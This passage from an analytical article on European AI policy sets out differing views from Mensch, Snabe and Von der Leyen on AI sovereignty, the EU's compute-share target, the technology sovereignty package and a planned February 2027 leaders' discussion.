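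Snabe shares Mensch's sense of urgency. He said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That is about what remained of the two years Mensch gave French deputies in May. But Snabe draws nearly the opposite conclusion. "The winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI," he said, but the society best at using it responsibly. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that he wants Europe to lead in transforming the industries where AI has the most potential. A company like Siemens could do that with models from anywhere, as long as it could rely on getting them.

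Von der Leyen sounded more like Mensch when she received the blueprint. She warned that a Europe relying on foreign AI would be "at the mercy of others". Her examples were President Trump's restrictions on foreign access to advanced models and China's proposed export controls. If China imposes them, the case for European open-weight models will be stronger.

The blueprint also proposes changes to taxation and the welfare state. These fit Hinton's concern that AI will take jobs and concentrate wealth, but the overlap again proves little, because any serious report on AI in European industry would have to consider what happens to states that depend on taxing wages.

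The EU now aims to triple its share of the world's AI computing, to 15% by 2030. Its capacity will have to more than triple, because the rest of the world is building too. If the world's total grew fivefold by then, Europe's capacity would have to grow fifteenfold. The seven gigafactories would slightly more than double Europe's current capacity.

The proposed laws that might carry out some of Mensch's advice also predate the briefing. The Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, with proposals for a second Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to *EU Review* (2026), from the Dublin think tank IIEA. The Commission wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology while avoiding conflict with the United States, and critics said the package might do neither. If ministers and the Parliament add a stronger preference for European suppliers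 to the cloud law, Mensch will have had many months and many other meetings to argue for it.

The clearest result of the Dublin meeting was the promise to discuss AI again in February 2027, which EconoTimes also reported. The date may partly reflect Costa's usual schedule, though. He held informal leaders' meetings in February 2025 and February 2026, each on a single large subject, and would have needed a subject for the next one.
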